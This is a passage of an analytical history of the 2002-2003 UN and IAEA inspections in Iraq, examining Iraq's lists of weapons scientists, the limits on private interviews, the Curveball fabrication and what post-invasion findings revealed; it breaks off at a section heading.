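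The inspectors could check parts of such a record. Iraq had to include details of personnel in its six-monthly declarations for monitored sites, so the inspectors could compare a person's claimed workplace with the staff declared there, then visit without notice and ask to meet the person. UNMOVIC also asked for original documents on budgets, imports and the use of key equipment, which would make it harder to alter one set of papers without contradicting another.

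The IAEA had already made some progress with this method. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes an updated Iraqi list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces. The IAEA judged that the list covered the great majority of the essential people. The agency paid particular attention to the group that had developed uranium enrichment centrifuges between 1987 and 1991.

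The IAEA used the list and interviews with centrifuge experts to work out what many members of the group had done. It found that less than a third of the staff remained at the company that had succeeded the group, and concluded that the core of expertise that existed in 1990 appeared to have largely broken up. This mattered because several governments suspected that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the IAEA's investigation of them found no evidence of another purpose. The dispersal of the centrifuge staff was separate evidence that the tubes were not for centrifuges.

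The finding was not conclusive. Iraq had supplied the information about workplaces, and a government can reassemble a scattered team or assign people to secret work while another employer still lists them as staff. Less than a third of a group could also be enough to restart research if it included the right people. The IAEA could give the finding some weight because it had interviewed experts from the group and visited 148 locations without finding a revived programme.

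Records of former staff, however complete, would also miss anyone who had joined since 1991. UNMOVIC found that staffing in Iraq's biological industries had grown by 10 to 20% since 1998, and that Iraq had put new emphasis on biotechnology in higher education and set up a genetic engineering facility. These changes could all have been civilian, but they meant that UNMOVIC needed staff records for whole sites as well as the career histories of people it already knew about.

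The employment records of former weapons scientists would also not have identified whoever moved the empty 122 mm chemical warheads that inspectors discovered at an ammunition depot on 16 January. Blix told the Council that the bunker was relatively new, so somebody must have moved the warheads there in the previous few years. Iraq said they were left over from 1991 and that it had overlooked them. Whichever account was right, the people who moved them were more likely to be soldiers or storekeepers than chemists.

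UNMOVIC hoped that Iraq's answers to its requests, combined with extensive inspections and monitoring, would raise confidence that nothing important was missing, though it did not expect complete certainty about the years without inspectors. The idea was sound, but UNMOVIC requested employment records only twelve days before the inspectors left.

### The papers in a scientist's home

In January inspectors found a box of about 3,000 pages in the home of an Iraqi scientist. Many of the papers dealt with laser enrichment, which uses finely tuned lasers to separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. Blix reported the find to the Council on 27 January.

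He said it supported a long-standing concern that Iraq might be distributing documents to private homes. He thought the case might not be isolated, and that Iraq might have placed the papers there deliberately to make them hard to find. Iraq replied that research staff sometimes took papers home from work.

Iraq's explanation may have been true, since scientists do keep copies of their own work, and 3,000 pages would fit in a large box. But after Haidar Farm, Blix had good reason to be suspicious. If officials wanted to protect their remaining files, private homes would have been a sensible place to put them.

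The contents of the box could have helped to decide between the two accounts. Papers about the scientist's own experiments would fit Iraq's version, but original files from other departments, or papers on projects he had never worked on, would be much harder to explain as work he had taken home. The IAEA described the documents as detailing Iraq's laser enrichment programme before 1991, and the man as a former Iraqi scientist. The find is therefore more relevant to whether Iraq's past disclosures were complete than to the suspicion that it had a weapon in 2003. The IAEA's description does not establish who had put the papers in the house or why.

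Inspectors could not conclude from a single box that Iraq had a policy of hiding files in homes. To find out, they would have needed to search the homes of other programme staff, and they needed names to do so. The personnel lists could supply these names, a use Blix had not mentioned when he explained why he wanted the lists. Staff therefore had another reason to stay off the lists, since inspectors might search the home of anyone named.

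Iraq promised to encourage people to allow access to private sites. It also appointed a commission under a former oil minister, General Amer Rashid, to look for documents on the forbidden programmes, with the power to search government offices, industry and private houses. Iraq probably would not have included private houses if it had been sure they held nothing relevant. However, Iraq was once again investigating itself, and by 7 March Blix had received only a few new documents on the weapons programmes.

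### Participants in the 1991 destruction and Blix's argument about records

In February Iraq gave UNMOVIC lists of people who had taken part in its unilateral destruction of chemical, biological and missile items in 1991. These were perhaps the most useful lists Iraq supplied, because the inspectors still had no reliable count of what it had destroyed.

On 7 March, Blix presented UNMOVIC's quarterly report to the Council. Iraq had claimed that its records of the biological programme were gone. Blix argued that if Iraq could still list in such detail who took part in the destruction more than eleven years earlier, "surely there must also remain records regarding the quantities" and other facts about what it had destroyed.

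The argument has some force. Iraq had supplied many names and had assigned people to different phases of the operation. The officials who did this may have worked from a duty roster or a report written at the time, which might also have recorded how many bombs or drums a team had handled. Blix also reminded the Council that Iraq had a highly developed bureaucracy.

But Iraq could have drawn up the lists without any record of the destruction. It could have asked a few officers who had been in command for names, then asked the men they named, and so on until it had most of them. People also tend to remember colleagues better than numbers. An officer might recall the ten men who had gone with him to a burial site, but not how many litres each tank had held.

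Surviving documents could also have contained names without quantities. An army unit's payroll for July 1991 would list who was serving in it, but not any weapons. Iraq had treated the destruction as secret, so its officials may have avoided recording it while the unit kept up its ordinary paperwork.

The lists therefore justified asking how Iraq had compiled them, but not the word "surely". UNMOVIC could have requested the source for each name and looked for details that people were unlikely to remember, such as exact dates, vehicle numbers or men who had been present for only one day. If Iraq had copied the names from a file, the inspectors could have asked to see the rest of the file. If Iraq had relied on memory, they could have questioned the participants separately about the same pit or convoy to see whether their accounts agreed.

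Blix was more careful when he discussed weapons. In June, he told the UN Security Council that "it is not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" merely because it is unaccounted for (*4768th meeting*, 2003). The same caution applies to missing records.

Blix had better evidence than the lists of participants that some relevant documents had survived. Iraq had recently handed over a 193-page ledger that it said covered everything the biological programme's purchasing office had imported from 1983 to 1990. It had also given UNMOVIC the air force document on chemical bombs that it had taken back from an inspector in 1998. Neither recorded what happened in the summer of 1991. In January Blix had also named other places to look, such as budgets, requests for funds, and reports on production and losses, which would have existed whether or not anyone kept notes of the destruction.

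In February Iraq also began to excavate Al Aziziyah, the firing range where it said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs filled with biological agents. UNSCOM had considered part of the site too dangerous to investigate fully. According to Arms Control Today, the new excavations accounted for 104 of the bombs and UNSCOM had earlier dug up 24, for a total of 128, or about 82%. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax, and UNMOVIC later had a laboratory determine the genotype of the bacteria (UNMOVIC, 2003).

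The excavations supported an important part of Iraq's account by showing that it had destroyed a large number of the bombs where it said it had. But the United Nations (2003) noted in its summary of UNMOVIC's May report that counting bombs could not show how much biological agent Iraq had destroyed, let alone how much it had made. People on the February lists might have helped establish the amount destroyed by describing what they had emptied into the ground and how full the containers were.

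The people who had helped destroy the weapons were less likely to know how much Iraq had produced. A soldier who buried 20 bombs could describe those 20, but would not know whether the factory had filled 157 or 200. To find that out, the inspectors needed to question production staff, and Iraq's lists of past programme staff were still incomplete. The inspectors also had little time to question the people Iraq had named. By the time they left, they had interviewed only a handful of the many said to have taken part in destroying the chemical and biological weapons.

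## Interviewing the people on the lists, December 2002 to March 2003

Between January and March 2003 UNMOVIC requested 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and held 14 of them, according to Arms Control Today. The IAEA interviewed 17 people it had selected, but only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder. The inspectors already knew the names of thousands of former weapons staff, and a longer list from Iraq could not solve their shortage of people who would talk freely.

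### The right to a private interview

Paragraph 5 of UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let the inspectors interview anyone they wished "in the mode or location" of their choice. They could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, help interviewees and their families travel abroad, and decide whether an Iraqi observer could attend. Blix told the Council in January that earlier interviews had supplied much valuable information, but that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some interviewees by sitting in and interrupting. The Council had let the inspectors choose the interview conditions because of this intimidation.

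The paragraph placed duties on the Iraqi government, so it was much less useful when a scientist said that he himself preferred to have a witness. The inspectors could decline to interview him on those terms, but they could not make him talk, and they could not easily prove that anyone had told him what to say. Iraq could therefore accept the right to private interviews in principle while every scientist refused one.

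### From a name to an appointment

The inspectors chose whom to interview and did not wait for Iraq's list. They had already interviewed two scientists when it arrived on 28 December, according to CNN's *Iraqi Government Gives U.N. List of Weapons Scientists* (2002). The second was Kathem Mujbel, a metallurgist. The IAEA (2002) knew that he had played no part in the old nuclear programme, but it was investigating the aluminium tubes that some governments thought were for centrifuges, and he knew something about them. Even a complete list of former weapons staff would not have led the agency to him.

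In late January UNMOVIC usually requested interviews a day in advance. The short notice left officials less time to coach a witness, though one evening was enough to tell him what to say. One meeting place was the Al Hayat Hotel. Blix said that the people he invited would speak only at the National Monitoring Directorate, or at least with an Iraqi official present.

The requests probably went through the Directorate, which handled most of the inspectors' other dealings with Iraq. The government certainly knew about them. One man arrived at the hotel with an official, and in February Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people who had refused had changed their minds. When an IAEA team flew to northern Iraq in January to interview someone at Al Jesira, a site that had processed uranium for the old programme, Directorate representatives were on the helicopter. Even if a scientist talked to the inspectors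 alone, the authorities knew about the meeting and could question him afterwards.

UNMOVIC and the IAEA responded differently when someone refused a private interview. According to the joint statement the IAEA published on 25 January, the person at Al Jesira refused, and the IAEA held the interview with a Directorate representative in the room. The same statement reports that two people refused to see UNMOVIC without a witness, and that UNMOVIC did not interview them.

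### How many people agreed

| Date of the count | People UNMOVIC had asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | Nobody accepted privacy |
| 28 January | 13 or 16 | Nobody accepted privacy |
| 28 February | 28 | Three had changed their minds after refusing |
| 7 March | 38 | Ten had accepted |
| Withdrawal, 18 March | 54 | 14 private interviews held |

Sources differ on how many interviews UNMOVIC had requested by late January. Blix told the Council on 27 January that it was 11. The inspectors' statement a day later gives 16 in the version published by the IAEA, but 13 in UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. Thirteen fits better with Blix's number, because UNMOVIC requested one interview on 26 January and another on the 27th, and he may have prepared his speech before either request. According to all three sources, nobody had accepted.

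At talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to give private interviews. Blix reported a week later that the pattern had not changed. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq announced that the three people had changed their minds immediately before the next round of talks, which began on 8 February. Blix told the Council on 7 March that seven of the ten acceptances had come in the previous week.

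Both improvements came just before a date that mattered to Iraq, which suggests that the government had considerable influence over the answers. If officials could find three willing witnesses on the eve of Blix's visit, they could presumably have found some earlier. Alternatively, scientists may have needed several weeks to believe that they had permission. The numbers are too small to show which explanation is right, and it is not clear that the pace held. After 7 March UNMOVIC requested 16 more interviews, but its total rose by only four before inspections stopped.

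The scientists' objections also changed. At first they brought a witness or insisted on having one, but later some came alone and objected to other terms. In February a biological scientist rejected both the location and the "mode" of the interview, and a missile expert rejected the mode, according to UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003). The dispute over mode was probably about tape recording, since Blix said in March that Iraq seemed to have encouraged interviewees to stop asking for minders or tapes.

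Private interviews also took a long time. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes interviews of about four hours with a senior scientist and about two and a half hours with a missile expert. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* adds that the inspectors never had enough interpreters who understood both the technical subjects and local Iraqi jargon. UNMOVIC could hardly have questioned hundreds of people before March, even if they had all agreed.

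UNMOVIC asked to see 54 people, a number equal to about 14% of the names on Iraq's December list for UNMOVIC's three fields and about 1.5% of those in the inspectors' own record. Iraq had argued that UNMOVIC already had plenty of people to meet, and the figures support it on quantity. But a better list could have helped UNMOVIC choose the 54 more carefully, for example by identifying who had run a particular production line in 1990.

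### Minders and tape recorders at the IAEA

The IAEA interviewed its 17 people at places it had chosen, and the interviewees set less strict conditions over time. The first interviewees refused to speak without an Iraqi observer. Later ones agreed to see the inspectors alone but insisted on a tape recording. In the end two people accepted an interview with neither an observer nor a tape. The agency also questioned individuals and groups at their workplaces during ordinary inspections.

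The IAEA's total of 17 includes people who spoke in front of an official or with a tape running, while Blix's total of 14 for UNMOVIC includes only those who accepted its terms. If those terms ruled out taping, as his remarks suggest, the comparable figure for the IAEA is two.

The agency nevertheless found most of the 17 interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's current nuclear capabilities. It could check much of what it heard. If an engineer explained how his factory turned an aluminium tube into a rocket, inspectors could compare his account with drawings, purchase orders and the tubes themselves, even if an official had been listening. UNMOVIC more often needed testimony because other evidence was missing, and a witness who contradicted Iraq's figures for anthrax or VX in front of an official would have taken a serious risk.

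UNMOVIC's stricter policy therefore suited its questions, and if UNMOVIC had given way in January, it might never have obtained any private interviews. But when it sent away a scientist who had brought a witness, it lost whatever he would have said with the witness present, including small technical details that might have led to a document or a site.

### What a refusal could mean

Scientists who refused to see the inspectors alone might have been hiding something. Blix told the Council that they might also have wanted evidence that they had not said anything the authorities "did not wish" them to say.

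Having a minder present would have been a sensible precaution even for a scientist with no secrets. If a chemist saw UNMOVIC alone on Monday and the inspectors drove straight to a hidden store on Thursday, officials would suspect him even if the tip had come from a satellite photograph, and he could not prove that he had said nothing. A minder could have confirmed that he had not told them. If Colin Powell was right that scientists had signed papers making disclosure punishable by death, he would have been foolish to go alone.

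Taping an interview protected the scientist in much the same way as having a minder present. It was somewhat better for the inspectors, because a tape recorder could not interrupt or stare at the scientist. But if the authorities obtained the recording, they could use it to coach the next person interviewed, just as they could use a minder's report.

Scientists may also have wanted protection against the inspectors. CNN reported that after the IAEA interviewed Mujbel, a metallurgist, in December, the inspectors' spokesman, Hiro Ueki, told reporters that Mujbel had given information about a military programme that had attracted attention because of its possible link to a secret nuclear programme. Mujbel protested publicly, and a Baghdad newspaper accused Ueki of exaggerating. Ueki then explained that he had not judged whether Iraq had such a programme. Outsiders could not tell whether Mujbel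 had chosen to complain or been told to. Either way, other scientists had seen that the UN might describe their answers publicly the same day, and that they might need to prove what they had said.

In January, everyone UNMOVIC asked refused a private interview, so a refusal did not help it identify which scientists had something to hide. A refusal would have been more informative if, for example, four other microbiologists from the same laboratory had agreed. By March some people were accepting, but only after the government had encouraged them to, so those who agreed may have been the people whose answers worried officials least. A scientist who was hiding something could also accept a private interview and lie.

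### Iraq's charge of spying

Iraqi officials repeatedly claimed in public that the inspectors' questions served intelligence purposes. On 27 January Blix called the allegations far-fetched. He said he might not defend every question an inspector had asked, but that Iraq knew the questions were not for intelligence work.

Blix also complained of harassment. Crowds had demonstrated outside UNMOVIC's offices and at inspection sites, which he thought was unlikely to happen without official encouragement. When five inspectors went sightseeing at a mosque, their hosts welcomed them and invited them back, but the Iraqi authorities protested that they had carried out an unannounced inspection and asked irrelevant questions.

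Iraq had made the same accusation against UNSCOM, and UNMOVIC later acknowledged that UNSCOM's reliance on a few governments had created a strong perception that it was under American influence. The Security Council had tried to correct this. UNMOVIC recruited almost all its inspectors as UN employees, whereas governments had lent and paid for most of UNSCOM's. This made the accusation less plausible, but UNMOVIC still used information from governments, and a scientist could not check who would read the notes of his interview.

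The accusation that the inspectors were spies probably made private interviews harder to obtain, whether or not Iraqi leaders believed it. It implied that anyone who met the inspectors alone was helping a foreign power that was preparing to attack. Officials who repeated it on television could therefore intimidate scientists without threatening any of them individually.

### The dispute over interviews abroad

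The United States wanted the inspectors to take scientists out of Iraq so that the scientists would feel safer. According to *US luring scientists with rewards* (2002), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, American officials also offered what amounted to a witness protection programme for defecting scientists and their families. This addressed the main weakness of interviews in Baghdad, which was that the government could reach witnesses afterwards. Including their families was essential because the authorities could otherwise punish them for what the witnesses said.

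Even so, the plan could not remove every threat, because a chemist who took his wife and children abroad might still have parents, brothers and cousins in Iraq. Resolution 1441 mentions "family members" but does not say how many relatives that covers.

General Amir al-Saadi, who had received Blix's request for the list, attacked the idea of interviewing scientists abroad on 30 December. He told a visiting Spanish delegation that the Americans hoped to sway scientists with promises, or perhaps threats, and might obtain false information. He said that others who had left Iraq for money and residence permits had told the United States what it wanted to hear. He thought Washington would use such statements to allege another material breach, and that if this failed, it would at least have begun to empty Iraq of its scientists. He said nobody could force a citizen to leave his country.

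Some of this was self-serving, because Saadi was defending the government's control over witnesses and may have been a potential witness himself. UNMOVIC asked to interview only 54 people, and losing them would not have left Iraq without scientists, although the American offer may have covered people the inspectors had not chosen.

His point about rewards was stronger. A scientist who hoped for asylum had a reason to seem important, and might fear that he had little to offer if he truthfully reported that his programme had ended in 1991. Inspectors could test a claim about a building by going there, but a claim about something that had since moved was much harder to disprove. Blix later said in an interview with Pomper and Kerr in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that intelligence professionals were very cautious about defectors' information and that Iraq had shown why. Defectors were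 the source for many of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested to UNMOVIC. The inspectors found something at only three of the suggested sites, and none of the finds concerned weapons of mass destruction.

The inspectors were slower than Washington to adopt the plan. Blix had ruled out taking people abroad without their consent. This fits the resolution, which allows inspectors to "facilitate" travel but not to compel it. The inspectors also had to decide where to hold the interviews, whom to invite, and what would happen to anyone who did not want to go back. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still studying the practical arrangements.

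By 7 March Blix had accepted the American argument that inspectors could not easily rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq, and he said he would request interviews abroad shortly. By the time inspections stopped, the IAEA had made its own arrangements for interviews abroad, including guarantees of asylum for those who wanted it, but had not begun any under those arrangements. It did interview three Iraqi exiles, who were easier to reach but could not have had recent first-hand knowledge of an Iraqi workplace unless they had left very recently.

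### How far the testimony could be believed

In June 2003 Blix (2003) told the Security Council that Iraq's totalitarian regime had "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews" (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). That included private interviews. Even when no minder was present, the government could still punish a witness afterwards.

Eleven days later Blix told Pomper and Kerr that, if inspections had continued, interviews would have been the most promising way to get more cooperation on substance. The two judgements are compatible if the inspectors used interviews mainly to find other evidence. A frightened engineer who mentioned a storekeeper's name or a delivery date gave them something they could check without having to trust him. Blix said that the big revelations about the nuclear programme in the 1990s had come in discussions with Jaffar Dhia Jaffar,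 who was living under the same government. The IAEA did not have to take Jaffar's word for them, because Maurizio Zifferero's team traced the programme through painstaking research.

Interviews were much weaker support for Iraq's main claim, that it had no forbidden weapons left. Scientists would have said this whether they knew it to be true or were afraid to say anything else. UNMOVIC later wrote that Iraq's false statements in the early years had made it almost impossible for the country to provide convincing evidence that it was hiding nothing more. Lies that other officials had told a decade earlier therefore made honest scientists harder to believe in 2003. To give their denials more weight, the inspectors would have needed many separate accounts to compare with the physical evidence, but UNMOVIC had managed only 14 private interviews when it left.

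## After the invasion: what the missing names turned out to mean

The war began on 19 March 2003, two days after UNMOVIC's last inspection. American-led teams searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make them, only some chemical munitions from before 1991. Iraq's personnel lists had been incomplete, as Blix had said, but there was no secret chemical or biological programme in which the missing people could have been working.

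In its compendium, a history of Iraq's programmes and the inspections completed in 2007, UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq carried out proscribed missile work between 1999 and 2002, while no inspectors were in the country. Iraq had named 685 current missile staff, its longest list, because it maintained that the missiles were legal. The chemical and biological lists were short, but neither field had a current violation, so anyone who took a short list as a sign of cheating would have suspected the wrong programmes.

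### What the Iraq Survey Group had that UNMOVIC lacked

David Kay, who had led the inspectors in the car park in 1991, was the first head of the Iraq Survey Group. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, succeeded him and published its main report in 2004.

UNMOVIC had held 14 private interviews, all while the Iraqi government could still punish the witnesses. The Iraq Survey Group could question the people who had run that government, many of them in American custody, and it had the state's captured files. Its witnesses included Tariq Aziz, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar and Saddam Hussein's presidential secretary. In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that knowledgeable witnesses should now feel free to speak, and that it should therefore be possible to establish the truth.

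This freedom led to at least one new disclosure. In 2004, Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. UNMOVIC treats this as an exception, because by 2007 it believed that most of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. A longer list of names would probably not have produced the admission. The biological programme was small and inspectors had questioned its leading figures since the 1990s, so they lacked only a witness who felt safe enough to correct the official account.

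The Iraq Survey Group could question prisoners, but a prisoner may blame a fallen ruler, play down his own role or say what he thinks will get him released. Comparing the prisoners' accounts with UNMOVIC's archive would have helped, but the two organisations hardly worked together. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), the occupying powers' search units had not asked UNMOVIC for any information or help by the end of May. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) adds that six months later the commission had seen only a public statement about the Iraq Survey Group's interim findings, without the interviews and documents behind them. UNMOVIC still had its record of more than 3,500 names but could no longer question anyone on it.

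### Scientists kept for a later programme

Saddam Hussein had no active programme for his scientists, but he wanted to keep them. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he told advisers as early as 1991 that he wanted the nuclear scientists fully employed. In meetings in 1991 and 1992 he ordered the heads of state-owned companies to stop key weapons scientists from leaving the country. His presidential secretary wrote that the scientists were to "preserve plans in their minds", and that Iraq was to destroy everything except knowledge.

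Jaffar thought that keeping the scientists was the only step Iraq took to prepare for new weapons programmes. He knew of no banned work after the Gulf War. Two other senior scientists recalled that in 1993 Hussein Kamel told a large audience of weapons scientists in Baghdad that the programmes would resume and expand once UNSCOM left.

The evidence for the order to retain the scientists is stronger than the evidence for a plan to restart the programmes. Several officials described the order, which they had to carry out. Some officials had heard Saddam Hussein say that he meant to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but others inferred it. Jaffar believed it but said he had never heard Saddam Hussein say it explicitly. Kamel's speech is more direct, but he left Iraq two years later.

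These findings weaken one of Blix's two reasons for wanting the lists, that they might show former weapons staff in peaceful jobs. Saddam Hussein wanted many of them in ordinary jobs so that their skills would survive. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq had also put chemical weapons experts to work in agricultural and pharmaceutical plants after the war with Iran, partly to preserve their expertise. An accurate list showing that a nerve-agent chemist now made pesticides would have been consistent with both a programme that had ended and one that Saddam hoped to revive. It could still have helped to show that nobody was making nerve agent at the time, which was the more urgent question in 2003.

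Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge project, was able to hide parts and documents from it even though the IAEA had known who he was for years. In June 2003 he gave them to American officials, having buried them in his garden after the Gulf War. He said the government had ordered him to bury them. Blix had suspected in January that Iraq was keeping papers in private homes, but in this case a complete list of personnel would have shown an official only whose garden to search.

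### How incomplete the lists were

UNMOVIC's compendium also provides an estimate of the real workforce to compare with the lists. According to its chapter *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*, between 1,500 and 2,000 people worked directly in the chemical programme from 1981 to 1991. They included about 60 specialists with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 technicians who operated equipment. About 100 people worked directly in the biological programme, of whom perhaps 25 were key staff.

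| Programme | Names Iraq gave in December 2002 | UNMOVIC's later estimate of direct staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 117 | 1,500 to 2,000, including about 860 specialists, engineers and technicians |
| Biological | 120 | about 100 |
| Missile | 156 | no total, but probably hundreds at one project alone |

Blix had asked for everyone from the leaders down to the technicians. By UNMOVIC's figures, that meant about 860 people in the chemical programme, of whom the December list named 117 (14%). By mid-March, after all its additions, Iraq had named at most 314 chemical staff (about 37%). The UN spokesman in Baghdad had told reporters that the list should go down only to scientists and engineers. That narrower group had about 260 people, and the December list covered less than half of them.

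Iraq had said in its defence that the names the inspectors had included porters, gardeners and guards. The estimates partly support this, since 43% to 57% of the chemical staff fell outside the three technical groups, depending on the true total. But by the same estimates, Iraq still left out hundreds of technicians and at least some engineers whom it should have named.

Iraq's December list for the biological programme, by contrast, was slightly longer than UNMOVIC's later estimate of everyone directly involved. In early 2003 the similar lengths of the chemical and biological lists suggested that Iraq had named only the senior people in each programme. It now seems more likely that Iraq named only people near the top of the chemical programme but included much more junior people from the biological one, which had few people to name.

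This weakens the theory that Iraq left out names to protect its most sensitive work. Iraq had denied the biological programme for four years and had the least credibility there, so an official who wanted to hide people had most reason to shorten that list. However, UNMOVIC calls the estimate used in this comparison a very rough approximation and derived it partly from Iraq's own declarations. Even with equal totals, the list may have included people with minor roles and omitted others with central ones.

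UNMOVIC's sources for the chemical programme help to explain why hiding names would have achieved so little. Iraq declared about 200 people by name, and UNMOVIC identified another 1,400 from documents, including a telephone directory of the Muthanna State Establishment, financial and production reports, and records of Ba'ath party meetings. Together, the 1,600 names come to at least 80% of the estimated workforce. UNMOVIC may not have extracted all of them by 2003, because it went on working through its archive after it left Iraq. But the inspectors already had the documents, so Iraqi officials could not have removed names from them.

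### The explanations reconsidered

At the time, the lists could have been short because of concealment, a narrow definition, haste or fear. The findings after the invasion rule out the possibility that Iraq left people out because they were still making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they do not show that every omission was innocent. Officials may have wanted to protect the scientists Saddam Hussein was keeping in reserve, or to keep inspectors away from people who knew about things Iraq had not declared, such as the destruction site.

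The first of these motives would have given Iraq a reason to hide its best people, but the nuclear lists do not show that it did. By March 2003 the IAEA had judged that Iraq had named the great majority of the essential staff. UNMOVIC's comparison for Muthanna is less favourable to Iraq, because the people missing from the list had done research or held responsible positions in production. Without knowing who they were, nobody can say whether Iraq left out its most capable people or those one level below.

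A narrow definition is still the best explanation for the chemical list, although the biological figures suggest that Iraq did not apply one consistently. Haste now looks like a weaker explanation for the omission of senior staff. Iraq's government could tell company directors which scientists to keep in the country, and it assembled a large audience of them in 1993, so it must once have known who they were. It may have had no similar record of technicians, who would also have been harder to find after ten years of job changes.

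Captured Iraqi records support the idea that fear distorted official paperwork. In The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), Amatzia Baram, a historian of Iraq who had worked with the records, said that Saddam Hussein's advisers believed they could survive only by keeping bad news from him. Kevin Woods, who studied the records for the US military, said in the same publication that the regime discouraged senior officers from communicating with one another and planted informers in every unit.

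If the National Monitoring Directorate worked the same way, it would have had trouble compiling a list from dozens of military factories, and its staff would have been reluctant to report that the list was too short. This is an inference from how the regime treated its generals and advisers. The three speakers did not discuss the personnel lists, and an internal order about whom to include would be much better evidence than a general account of life under Saddam Hussein.

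Captured records can also be misleading. David Palkki, another of the speakers, said that Kamel told Saddam Hussein in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. UNMOVIC found that Iraq's tabun and sarin were only about 40 to 60% pure and that its VX decomposed within days or weeks. It also thought that some of Muthanna's reports of success were exaggerated or misleading. Frightened or ambitious officials had written such reports for their superiors, and foreign analysts who obtained them would have had authentic documents that overstated what Iraq could do. The inspectors' rule of thumb that internal papers are more reliable than declarations therefore needs to be applied with care.

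### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The best-known false report about Iraqi weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had been on the staff of a secret programme, working on laboratories built into lorries, which could make biological agents and drive away before inspectors arrived. Germany passed his reports to the United States, but the CIA did not get to question him until a year after the invasion.

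Colin Powell used the account in his February 2003 speech to the Security Council. He said that an eyewitness had supervised one of the plants, that 12 technicians had died after an accident there in 1998, and that three other sources supported the story.

UNMOVIC had received information about mobile laboratories before its inspections began. It could not search every lorry in Iraq, so inspectors looked for sites where a mobile laboratory could park and connect to services such as water and power, as Blix told the Council. When they asked Iraq about its mobile equipment, it denied having any mobile biological units and supplied photographs of legitimate vehicles that it thought might have prompted the reports. Inspectors found no evidence of mobile laboratories but could not rule them out, because the lorries might have been elsewhere.

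UNMOVIC could not check Curveball himself, though this would have been easier than checking the lorries, because governments gave it information without access to the sources or their names. It therefore could not look him up in its own record, compare his dates of employment with a staff list or ask his former colleagues what he had done. Nor could it tell whether the supporting sources were independent of him or had repeated the same rumour. The account of 12 technicians dying in 1998 could also have been tested, since their deaths should have left gaps in the workplace's payroll and families who remembered them. For that, UNMOVIC would have needed their names or the employment records it asked for in March.

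American investigators made some of these checks after the invasion. They found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he said the mobile work began. The CIA withdrew his reports as fabrications in 2004, and in 2011 he publicly admitted that he had invented the story.

An ordinary employment record had contradicted the claim, which is a strong argument for collecting such records. But it might not have changed anyone's mind in 2002. If Iraq had produced a paper showing that it had dismissed the key witness against it seven years earlier, Washington would have had good reason to suspect a forgery. Germany also had a reason to withhold the man's name, because if he had been telling the truth, an inquiry in Baghdad could have endangered his relatives.

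The search for the lorries briefly seemed to succeed in spring 2003, when American forces found trailers they described as mobile biological plants. Blix said the trailers didn't match the information or the pictures Iraq had given UNMOVIC, and declined to judge them from published material. American investigators later concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

UNMOVIC gives examples of both useful and faulty intelligence. Information from a government about imports of growth medium had helped to expose the real biological programme in 1995, while Curveball's report is its example of information that was "misleading, wrong or outdated". The inspectors could trace the growth medium to a supplier, a quantity and a set of drums, but Curveball's account depended on a person they could not identify and vehicles they could not find.

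### What happened to the scientists

Iraq had warned since 1991 that giving inspectors the names of its scientists would put the scientists at risk. After the invasion many of them were harmed or detained, though it is much harder to show that the lists were the cause.

Amir al-Saadi, who had received Blix's request for the names, surrendered in Baghdad in April 2003, and American forces held him for more than a year. In the same month they captured Hossam Mohammed Amin, whose directorate had delivered the lists. They held Rihab Taha, a leader of the biological programme, until December 2005. Mohammed Munim al-Izmerly, a chemist, died in American custody in early 2004, and an Iraqi post-mortem attributed his death to a blow to the head.

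Nobody needed the lists to find the first three, because Saadi and Amin had appeared at televised press conferences and Taha had been notorious since the 1990s. The occupying powers had also not asked UNMOVIC for information by the end of May, which makes it less likely that they used its files for the first arrests. The inspectors could still bear some responsibility, because information from the UNSCOM years had reached Western governments and may have included names.

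Gunmen killed many Iraqi academics and professionals in the years after the invasion, including some scientists. The killers had many possible motives, including sectarian hatred, ransom and revenge on former members of the Ba'ath party. It is unclear from the deaths alone whether being named to the UN put scientists in more danger. An investigator would have to show that the killers had obtained a list, or at least that listed scientists died more often than colleagues whom Iraq had left off.

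People who worked for the inspectors were in danger too. The bombing of the UN's Baghdad headquarters on 19 August 2003 killed two of UNMOVIC's Iraqi employees. A second attack near the building in September injured two more.

The scientists had also suffered under Saddam Hussein, whose order to company directors barred anyone his government considered a key weapons scientist from leaving the country. This changes the meaning of the dispute over interviews abroad. Saadi had complained that Washington wanted to empty Iraq of its scientists, and the government had been trying to keep them in for eleven years. For a scientist who wanted to emigrate, being on his own government's list of valuable people was a disadvantage whether or not the UN saw it.

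In December 2003 the State Department announced a programme to employ former Iraqi weapons scientists in civilian research and reconstruction, with about $2 million in initial funding. Its officials worried that unemployed specialists might sell their skills to other countries or to terrorists. To run the programme, officials would have to identify the specialists, so in this case being on a list could have helped a scientist find work.

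### What UNMOVIC concluded about people as evidence

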